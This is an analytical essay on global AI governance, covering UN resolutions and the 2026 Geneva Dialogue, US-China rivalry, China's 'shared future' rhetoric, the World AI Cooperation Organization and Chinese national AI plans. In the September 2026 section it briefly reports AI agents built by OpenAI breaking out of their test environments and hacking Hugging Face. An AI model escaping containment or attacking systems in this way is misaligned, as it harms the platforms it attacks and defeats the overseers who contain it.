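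The American complaint exaggerates the panel's power. The US representative urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, but the panel's 40 experts can hardly do either, since they summarise published research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The complaint makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might do next. Uruguay, speaking at the same meeting for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries at the UN), recalled the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. The Assembly has also told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities. A government that wants to set its own AI policy has some reason to object early. The US representative also described AI as one of the technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

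China gives up little by supporting the three resolutions, since none of them requires it to slow its AI industry or open it to inspection. CSIS argued that Beijing sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. In the September 2025 debate, the Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly meaning American export controls.

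Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw value in countries coordinating on actual harm from AI.

### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts the figures higher, at over 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

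This time the United States attended, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Washington had not changed its position on UN governance, as Kratsios would make clear in September.

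Before the meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These rankings depend on who chose to respond, but they fit the resolutions, in which governments give far more detail about access and skills than about dangerous models. A promise to build capacity abroad does not require the United States or China to slow down, and the two could even compete to fulfil it by supplying poorer countries with their own systems.

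States agreed on little else. The blog EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement by the Group of 77 and China or in those by Türkiye and Japan, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. All of them had let the 2024 resolutions pass, which contain long passages on human rights. In the blog's view, access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the one recurring theme on which the UN could obtain real commitments.

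The scientific panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. They warned that by the time the evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, but without recommending policies, the panel is poorly placed to act on that warning.

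In September the Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern it; AI must respect human rights and protect children; and no government, company or institution can govern it alone. Probably no government would need to change its policy to agree with these points, except perhaps the American government on the last one.

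### September 2026: more alarm, same disagreement

When heads of state and government gathered in New York in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

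On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose binding measures, but this meeting was a briefing, with no vote on new rules. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The heads of two leading American AI companies asked for much more. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify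 compliance. Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Unlike anything in the three Assembly resolutions, a verified ban would be a promise that a state could be caught breaking.

### "Benefit" without compute or a say

Governments of poorer countries have complained that a promise that AI will benefit them means little if they can neither run AI themselves nor influence how others build it. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism" in the September 2025 debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that people outside the communities most affected too often control both the technology and the data, and he called for alternatives developed in Africa.

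The distribution of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, supports the complaint. By the scientific panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the resulting choice for other countries between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. Either way, they depend on technology they did not develop and do not fully control. Such a country may benefit a good deal from AI but has little protection if the supplier changes its terms.

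Participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that international forums had created places to talk but had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency", according to the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group that includes technology companies.

Defenders of the UN process reply that a forum open to every country at least lets weaker countries help set the agenda. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, though he concedes that this makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to influence AI governance.

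The documents partly support this reply. The 2024 capacity-building resolution does not mention computing power. In 2025 it was on the Dialogue's official list of topics, and in 2026 the co-chairs named it among the gaps that decide which countries can develop AI. Poorer countries have therefore helped to make the discussion more concrete. They have not yet secured the computing power itself, since the co-chairs called for "sustained investment" without naming anyone who would pay. China offers such countries another route through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it.

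Chatham House thought the UN process could do most for countries outside the rivalry, for instance by helping them agree on common terms and ways to report incidents. It could not impose binding limits on the United States or China. That seems right, so the Dialogue could achieve its aims without slowing the race.

### What a government would have to change

A government with an advanced AI industry could comply with nearly everything in the three resolutions without changing what it does. It need not transfer technology unless it agrees to the terms. It need not slow the development of frontier models, because the members never asked for that. It also owes no particular sum. The Assembly told the secretary-general to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, rather than paying for the new bodies through the UN's binding budget, as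 it could have done.

The request to stop using AI systems that violate human rights is the main exception, at least as written. A government that took the rest of the resolutions seriously would also have much to do, such as funding training abroad or requiring tests before a model's release. But many governments already do some of this for their own reasons, so taking these steps would be weak evidence that the resolutions had influenced them.

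So far, the resolutions have mostly changed the UN itself, which now has a panel, an annual report and a meeting that did not exist in 2024. These could matter later if they give rivals a shared account of the dangers. The second Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Their "common understandings" are meant to inform a review of the Global Digital Compact that September, but the first Dialogue's co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue will continue.

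## What does China mean by a shared future for mankind in AI?

China's version of the pledge that AI should benefit everyone uses a foreign-policy phrase that is older than its AI diplomacy, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*. Officials used to translate it as "community of common destiny" and now translate it as "community with a shared future for mankind", though the Chinese has not changed. The older translation is closer to the original, since *mingyun* means fate or destiny, but the newer one sounds less fatalistic.

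Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, told the Communist Party's congress in 2007 that the people of the mainland and Taiwan were a community of common destiny, tied by blood. In his report to the next congress, in November 2012, he extended the idea to all mankind and asked countries to consider one another's legitimate concerns while pursuing their own interests. Xi became party leader that month and made the phrase the motto of his foreign policy. He used it in Moscow in 2013, on his first foreign trip as president, and built speeches around it at the United Nations in New York in 2015 and in Geneva in 2017. The party added it to its constitution in October 2017, and in March 2018 the legislature added the aim of building such a community to the preamble of the state constitution.

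An official drafting a Chinese text about AI would therefore probably include the phrase whatever the text's purpose, so the sentences around it are a better guide to what China wants.

### A slogan at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats began placing the phrase in UN texts in early 2017 and met little resistance at first. That March, all 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, voted for resolution 2344 on Afghanistan, which contains the phrase.

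A year later the United States objected to the same phrase. China had included it in a resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" that it proposed to the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states. The Council adopted the text as resolution 37/23 by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions. The United States cast the only vote against, and its delegate argued that such feel-good language would help autocratic governments at the expense of the people whose rights they are supposed to respect. In 2020 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and India objected to the phrase "shared vision of a common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, which they found too close to the Chinese slogan. The negotiators reworded it.

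One objection to the phrase is that Chinese officials cite its appearance in UN resolutions as a sign that the world supports Xi's ideas, so each new appearance gives them another endorsement to quote. Another is that if human rights become a matter of cooperation between governments, a person with a complaint against their own government may have nowhere to take it. Chinese officials reply that the phrase only restates the purposes of the UN Charter.

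At Bletchley, the United States accepted the phrase "for the good of all", which means much the same as "a shared future for mankind". Its objection to the Chinese phrase seems to be less about the idea of universal benefit than about whose phrase it is and what China attaches to it.

### What stands beside the phrase

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules. The English text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), uses the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind" once, near the beginning, where China hopes that AI will benefit humanity and contribute to such a community. China does not define the community or say what any member would receive, but it is more specific about what governments may do.

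China wants every country, whatever its size, power or "social system", to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The mention of social systems means a one-party state has the same claim to the technology as a democracy. China also says that anyone supplying AI to other countries should respect those countries' "national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws". This would protect a small country from a foreign company that ignored its privacy rules, but it would also oblige the company to follow that country's censorship rules.

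China lists four practices that it opposes. Two are the illegal collection of personal data and the use of AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other states. The other two restrict access to technology. They are "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China names no offender, but most readers would have understood it to mean the United States. China had itself put a barrier in the supply chain in August 2023, when it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips.

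In the Initiative, China also asks for tests based on a system's level of risk, AI that people can review and trace, and human control at all times. It wants countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI, a subject the summits and the General Assembly left out. It does not propose limiting anyone's most capable models.

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* came out on 4 July 2024 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, three days after the General Assembly adopted the Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building. It calls for development and safety to be pursued together and for developing countries to have more representation, and it names the United Nations as the main channel for governance. It also covers public education and the use of AI to improve daily life. It says less about sovereignty than the Initiative does and uses more of the vocabulary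 that Western governments use at summits.

China released its own 13-point plan at the same conference a year later, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full text published by the state news agency Xinhua, calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A model that anyone may download comes fairly close to this, but the chips and engineers needed to run it do not. The plan therefore covers infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and training as well as open models.

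### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, when he opened it. The official English text of his speech, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), does not contain the words "shared future". He spoke of AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity" and of "a just and equitable system for global AI governance". The omission makes the phrase look less essential to China's AI policy than the demands that have accompanied it since 2023, most of which he repeated. China may not have dropped the phrase, however, as it is still in the country's constitution.

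He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He wanted help for poorer countries so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice". He also offered 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries, and centres for applying AI with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

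Xi also warned about AI escaping human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean, because Chinese officials use "control" in several senses, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a modest but real shift, which she linked to Chinese models approaching the frontier. While Chinese models lagged, Beijing had treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem.

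Xi wanted laws, monitoring and emergency plans so that AI "gallops with both speed and stability". Neither the warning nor the offers included a proposal to slow AI development.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed at the 2025 conference. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity".

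This puts a benefit-for-all pledge into a treaty, which none of the summits had done, but the legal form makes only a limited difference. *The World AI Cooperation Organization Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, describes the organization as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any member's AI development. Members also stay free to work with countries outside it.

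The same report lists the organisation's planned work, starting with capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The organisation would also match countries that have AI technology with countries that want it, encourage shared open-source projects, and support the United Nations and the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards, and India's World, an Indian foreign-affairs magazine, mentions a Council and a Secretariat. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect a laboratory, restrict a model or punish a member.

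Outsiders could not check this against the agreement at first. Two days after the signing, the international lawyer András Hárs wrote in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that the founding text was not public and that little was known about the organisation's budget, structure or admission rules. He still described it as created to regulate AI, which goes further than the Chinese descriptions.

Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty on 16 July. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Among the African and Asian signatories were South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica,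 according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University. That makes 37, but Chinese officials now count 38 founding members. The other member may be a later signatory, or China itself, since reports differ on whether China was one of the original 29.

Most of the world's AI industry outside China is in countries that did not sign, including the United States, every member of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. India also stayed out, which Hárs attributed partly to Pakistan's membership and partly to India's interest in European-style regulation. Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand did not sign either, although Thailand's leader came to Shanghai for the conference.

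In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, but barely a quarter as many have become founding members of its AI organisation. Co-sponsoring a resolution is free, while members of a new body may have to help fund it and will have to explain their membership to Washington. Some countries may also be waiting to read its rules. Still, the gap is a useful measure of how far support for China's wording extends to joining a Chinese institution.

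China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and was still working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Are Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Kazakov, 2026, *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted*). WAICO is therefore still too new to have a track record.

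### Friends and doubters

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs thought that Guterres had avoided endorsing it. They could both be right, because Guterres could describe WAICO's origins without recommending it. He said more plainly that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further and thought that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI worldwide.

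The organisation also differs from what China asked for in 2023, when it supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an institution to govern AI. WAICO promises to follow the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN and based in Shanghai. A UN body would have needed the agreement of many more governments, including some that reject global governance of AI altogether. China may have concluded that getting this agreement would take a long time. It also gained a good deal of influence by setting up its own organisation.

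Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, months before the start of Pax Silica, a US-led framework for AI supply chains among allies and partners. WAICO therefore cannot have started as a reply to Pax Silica, although George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, saw it as China's answer (Ng and Chan 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press). The membership lists do look like those of rival groups, since India, Japan and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO. The rivalry may have made both governments more eager to recruit.

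Hárs suggested that Ethiopia and Kenya had "little choice" about joining because of their debts to China, but he gave no evidence of pressure. Ethiopia's technology ministry said the country joined out of commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), but a ministry would say this whether or not there had been pressure. A poor country with little computing power has an obvious reason to accept free training, even if it owes China nothing.

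### Development aid, or a sales network?

The argument that China's offer is a sincere development programme rests on its consistency. Each text since 2023 includes help for poorer countries, and by 2026 the offer included numbers and a deadline. The amounts are modest. Five thousand training places over five years come to seven or eight a year for each of the roughly 130 countries in the UN's main bloc of developing states. Xi did not mention a sum of money or any computing power for those countries, though they badly lack computing power. A small programme can still be sincere, and many donors start with training. China would give stronger evidence of sincerity by supplying computing power that the recipients controlled.

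Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads the offer as a bid for customers and influence. In DigiChina's collection, she called WAICO a way of moving poorer countries onto China's AI "stack", meaning its chips, models and software. She thinks the popularity of China's open models gives it a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on that stack. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW made a similar point more gently, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

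The planned work of WAICO fits this reading well. An organisation that matches buyers with suppliers and harmonises their standards should benefit the member with the most to sell, which is China. Open models fit it less well, because a country that has downloaded one can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, unlike a service that a foreign company can switch off. The country would still depend on others for chips and for the next version.

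China and the United States both want other countries to adopt their technology, and both present this as good for those countries. They may be sincere even though they stand to gain commercially. Poorer countries may benefit from the competition, particularly if they can take training from one side and computing from the other. Schaefer thought the Chinese offer more attractive than most, but noted that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had not been especially successful. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before calling it a success.

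### A complaint in universal language

Much of what China says about mankind and AI is also a complaint about American export controls. In 2023 China objected to "unilateral coercive measures", and in 2026 it objected instead to "overstretching" national security. By November a commentary in an official newspaper, reprinted by Economic Daily as *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), was contrasting China with certain countries that build "digital walls" and "small circles". This is what we would expect if China were using universal language to put pressure on a rival.

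But the complaint takes up only two of the Initiative's 30-odd sentences. Most of the text, including the parts on testing, privacy, discrimination and aid, would still make sense if Washington lifted its controls. The universal argument can also be valid even though it suits China. A rule that keeps advanced chips from Chinese buyers may affect other countries too, and their governments can reasonably question Washington's right to decide.

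China has offered no test for telling a genuine security concern from an overstretched one, which weakens its position. Without one, each government will consider its own concerns genuine. In July 2026 Arcesati noted reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models, and wondered whether the motive was safety or fear of losing know-how. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. China could defend these controls as a way to prevent misuse, much as the United States defends its own.

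### Does "mankind" mean people or governments?

In China's account, countries have equal rights to AI and governments have sovereignty. Individuals appear mostly as people whom governments and developers should look after. The Initiative is "people-centered" and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender, but it gives citizens no claim against their own government if its AI discriminates against them. Neither the Initiative nor Xi's 2026 speech uses the words "human rights", and Hárs found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO.

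Leaving human rights out of a text is weak evidence of intent on its own, since the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States endorsed, does not mention them either. China has also accepted texts that do, at Bletchley, in Paris and in the General Assembly. The pattern in the documents that China writes itself is stronger evidence, because they give the right to develop AI to states. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggested a harder test, which is Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data and minority languages so that it relies less on Chinese models. Xi told his audience in Shanghai that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures, yet Costigan found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the Taiwanese effort. Nobody has made Beijing answer the question, but her guess seems likely to be right.

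Some Chinese thinkers have a more radical idea of putting mankind first. In *The Tianxia System* (2005), the philosopher Zhao Tingyang revived the ancient concept of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", to describe a political order that takes the whole world as its unit and treats nobody as an outsider. He criticised international bodies as places where states bargain over national interests and no one speaks for the world. By that standard, WAICO is another such body, because its members are sovereign states and it promises not to constrain them. The political scientist William Callahan replied in 2008 that an order with no outside could easily become a new hierarchy with China at the top. Official policy is much more cautious than Zhao's philosophy and keeps national borders in place.

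Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has spoken of mankind in another sense, as a species facing a common danger. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction and that people have not yet found a way to protect themselves. Chinese state media rarely show scholars disagreeing with the government on these questions. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reported only praise from experts for Xi's speech, but this is weak evidence of what those experts say in private.

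Zeng's sense of a shared future would give rivals the best reason to slow down, because an AI that nobody controls would harm everyone, including its builders. Xi's reference to loss of control brings official language a little closer to Zeng's view. But the principle China has repeated most consistently is that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and a government can fully honour that principle while building AI as fast as it can.

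## What do China's national plans say about leading in AI?

Chinese diplomats call for every country to have an equal right to AI, but China's ministries and provinces work from plans that aim to put China ahead. The most explicit is the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, translated into English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). In it, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It identified the competitors only as "the world's major developed countries", which it said were using AI to strengthen their economies and security, and it wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in response.

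The cabinet acknowledged weaknesses including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It planned for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion at the time) in 2030.

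The cabinet briefly mentioned humanity, saying it wanted the spread of AI to serve "humanity's sustainable development", in a paragraph that ends with "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". It also promised to take part in global AI governance and to speed up the use of AI in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, but it did not promise to share the gains.

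### Xi's two lessons on AI

About every six weeks, the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, hears a lecture from an expert, and Xi Jinping then gives his own view. State media publish a summary, which lower officials also use to learn what their leaders want. Two of these sessions have been about AI.

In October 2018, Xi Jinping described AI as a way for China to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). He wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". That spring, an American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, had nearly put it out of business, which showed the danger of depending on foreign suppliers. Xi wanted AI to improve Chinese people's lives, and the translated summary of his remarks contains nothing about humanity as a whole.

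By the second session, in April 2025, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for two and a half years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with its models. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, records Xi again asking for self-reliance, this time through an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also spoke of how to "win superiority in the field of AI". But he ended by saying that AI can be "an international public good that enriches all of humanity", and that China should help poorer countries build their technological abilities.

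In DigiChina's collection of comments on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought Xi had borrowed the "public good" language from international statements on AI safety. He may be right, though Chinese officials had called the Belt and Road an international public good for years. Either way, Xi used a phrase that suits foreign audiences when speaking to the party's most senior domestic body.

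### Targets for everyone else

Four months later, the State Council turned the emphasis on applications into instructions. In its "AI Plus" policy, in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), it tells provinces and ministries to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, daily welfare, government and global cooperation. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. On global cooperation, the State Council gives no numbers but asks officials to treat AI as a public good for humanity and to help the global South.

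China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's forum on the plan. The new plan also describes the outside world in darker terms. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by EUCLERA, an EU-funded project on Chinese law, says that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and that rivalry between major countries is more intense than ever, without naming any country. The Chinese text, printed by northnews.cn (2026), calls this rivalry *daguo boyi*, and *boyi* is also the Chinese word for a game in game theory.

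The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in a list of areas where China depends on others or fears that it does, including chips, machine tools and basic software. AI is not on the list, although it needs the chips. The measures therefore have a narrower purpose than the bid for leadership that MIT FutureTech linked them to.

| Document | Rivals | Leadership | Security | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
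| Development plan, 2017 | "major developed countries" | "world's primary AI innovation center" | "elevate national defense strength" | "humanity's sustainable development" |
| Study session, 2018 | "global science and technology competition" | "front ranks" of AI theory | Core technologies "in our own hands" | Nothing |
| Study session, April 2025 | None described | "win superiority" | "autonomously controllable" systems | "international public good" |
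| AI Plus, August 2025 | None described | "take the lead" in adoption | "maintaining and shaping national security" | "international public good" |
| Five-Year Plan, 2026 | "hegemony and power politics" | "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" | "independent, controllable" systems | A global AI ecosystem of "shared benefits" |

### Where the army comes in

China's cabinet included military AI in its 2017 plan, whereas the summit declarations and UN resolutions left it out. In a section on "military-civilian integration", the cabinet called for AI to support command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment, and for civilian researchers to join defence projects. The plan's principle of "Open-Source and Open" also covers the two-way conversion of military and civilian technology, alongside sharing between companies and universities.

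The armed forces then took up AI in their own doctrine. In a defence white paper of July 2019, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war in which AI helps to sense, decide and strike. The paper also has a chapter on how the armed forces contribute to a community with a shared future for mankind, which China's neighbours might find hard to reconcile with preparing for such warfare. In October 2022, Xi told the party congress to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

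AI Plus is a civilian policy by comparison. It mentions national security in a passage about policing, disaster relief and control of the internet, and its targets concern consumers and companies. But a foreign defence ministry that reads it beside the 2017 plan has good reason to assume that China's army will use whatever the civilian programme produces. A Chinese promise about civilian benefits therefore does not address the main American security fear. China is not unusual in this respect, since the United States also wants AI for its armed forces.

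### Is "dominance" a fair word?

How ambitious Xi sounds depends heavily on the translation. CSET has him wanting to "win superiority", while the newsletter Sinocism has him wanting to "gain the advantage", a much more modest goal. The Chinese noun, *youshi*, can mean either "superiority" or "advantage".

The Five-Year Plan is even harder to interpret. EUCLERA's translators wrote that China seeks "a dominant position of technological development", which sounds like the American wording. They also used "dominant position" for the role of companies in Chinese innovation, where Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, prefers "mainstay status". In the passage on technology, the Chinese term is *zhigaodian*, or high ground, which is translated as "commanding heights" in the 2017 plan. This competitive, military metaphor implies an advantage over rivals, but not control over them.

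If a dominance strategy is a policy to lead all other countries and keep the lead, the 2017 plan mostly qualifies. It calls for China to be first by 2030 and to build a "first-mover advantage", which implies an intention to keep the lead, although much less of the plan is about keeping the lead than about gaining it. The later documents qualify less clearly, because their firmest targets are for adoption and self-reliance. None of the five documents has a phrase as blunt as the American aim, quoted by Chorzempa, of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

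That difference in tone is weak evidence of a difference in ambition. China's government regularly condemns hegemony, so it could hardly declare hegemony as a goal, and because China is behind, it has less reason to talk about being unchallenged. "Leadership" or "primacy" is the fairer word for what China has put in writing.

### First place, or a full toolbox?

People who think China seeks primacy can point out that its cabinet set the 2030 goal five years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips, so the goal cannot be a reaction to them. They can also cite the newer plan, which includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and research on routes to general AI. Chorzempa noted the plan's military metaphors, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and its frequent calls to "accelerate". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society summed up the April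 2025 session as "game on for AI supremacy".

Triolo's reasoning is less aggressive than his phrase. He thought China's leaders saw falling behind in AI as close to an existential threat, and increasingly believed that the United States wanted a decisive advantage and would use it. If he is right, they are racing partly out of fear, and a believable American pledge would have to ease that fear.

The other argument is that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI throughout industry and prevent foreigners from cutting off its supply. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that Beijing is not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would rather use AI to strengthen the rest of the economy. Policy details support him. The Five-Year Plan includes only a clause about "exploring pathways" for general AI, and the government's 2026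 work report does not mention it, as the writer Johanna Costigan pointed out in DigiChina's forum. AI Plus sets dates and percentages for adoption but none for building the world's most capable model.

China also uses financial incentives to pursue independence. According to Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the forum, the finance ministry proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Chinese chips are still worse than American ones, so these measures would make little sense if the only aim were to have the best model as soon as possible.

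Chan conceded that China's approach is partly a result of necessity, because its companies lack the chips and capital of their American competitors. A government in that position would talk about efficiency and adoption whatever its long-term goals were. China's priorities could change if chips became plentiful. DeepSeek and Alibaba already say that they want to build AGI.

The two readings are also easier to combine than their advocates sometimes suggest. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing saw adoption as the way to *win* its competition with the United States. On the evidence so far, Chinese officials are working on adoption and independence in the hope that this will lead to primacy.

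China's goals of adopting AI widely and becoming self-sufficient affect the rivalry differently. A Chinese hospital that uses AI well takes nothing from an American one, so both countries can succeed at adoption. Self-sufficiency is harder for the US government to welcome, because export controls could no longer slow China if it made all its own chips.

### Gifts that can be downloaded

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Beijing's best evidence that it is sincere in calling AI a public good. A clinic in Kenya can adapt one to its needs without paying a Chinese company or asking its permission. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

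China's cabinet has also supported openness. It endorsed "open-source sharing" in 2017, and in its later AI Plus plan it encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open projects and to recognise such work when assessing staff.

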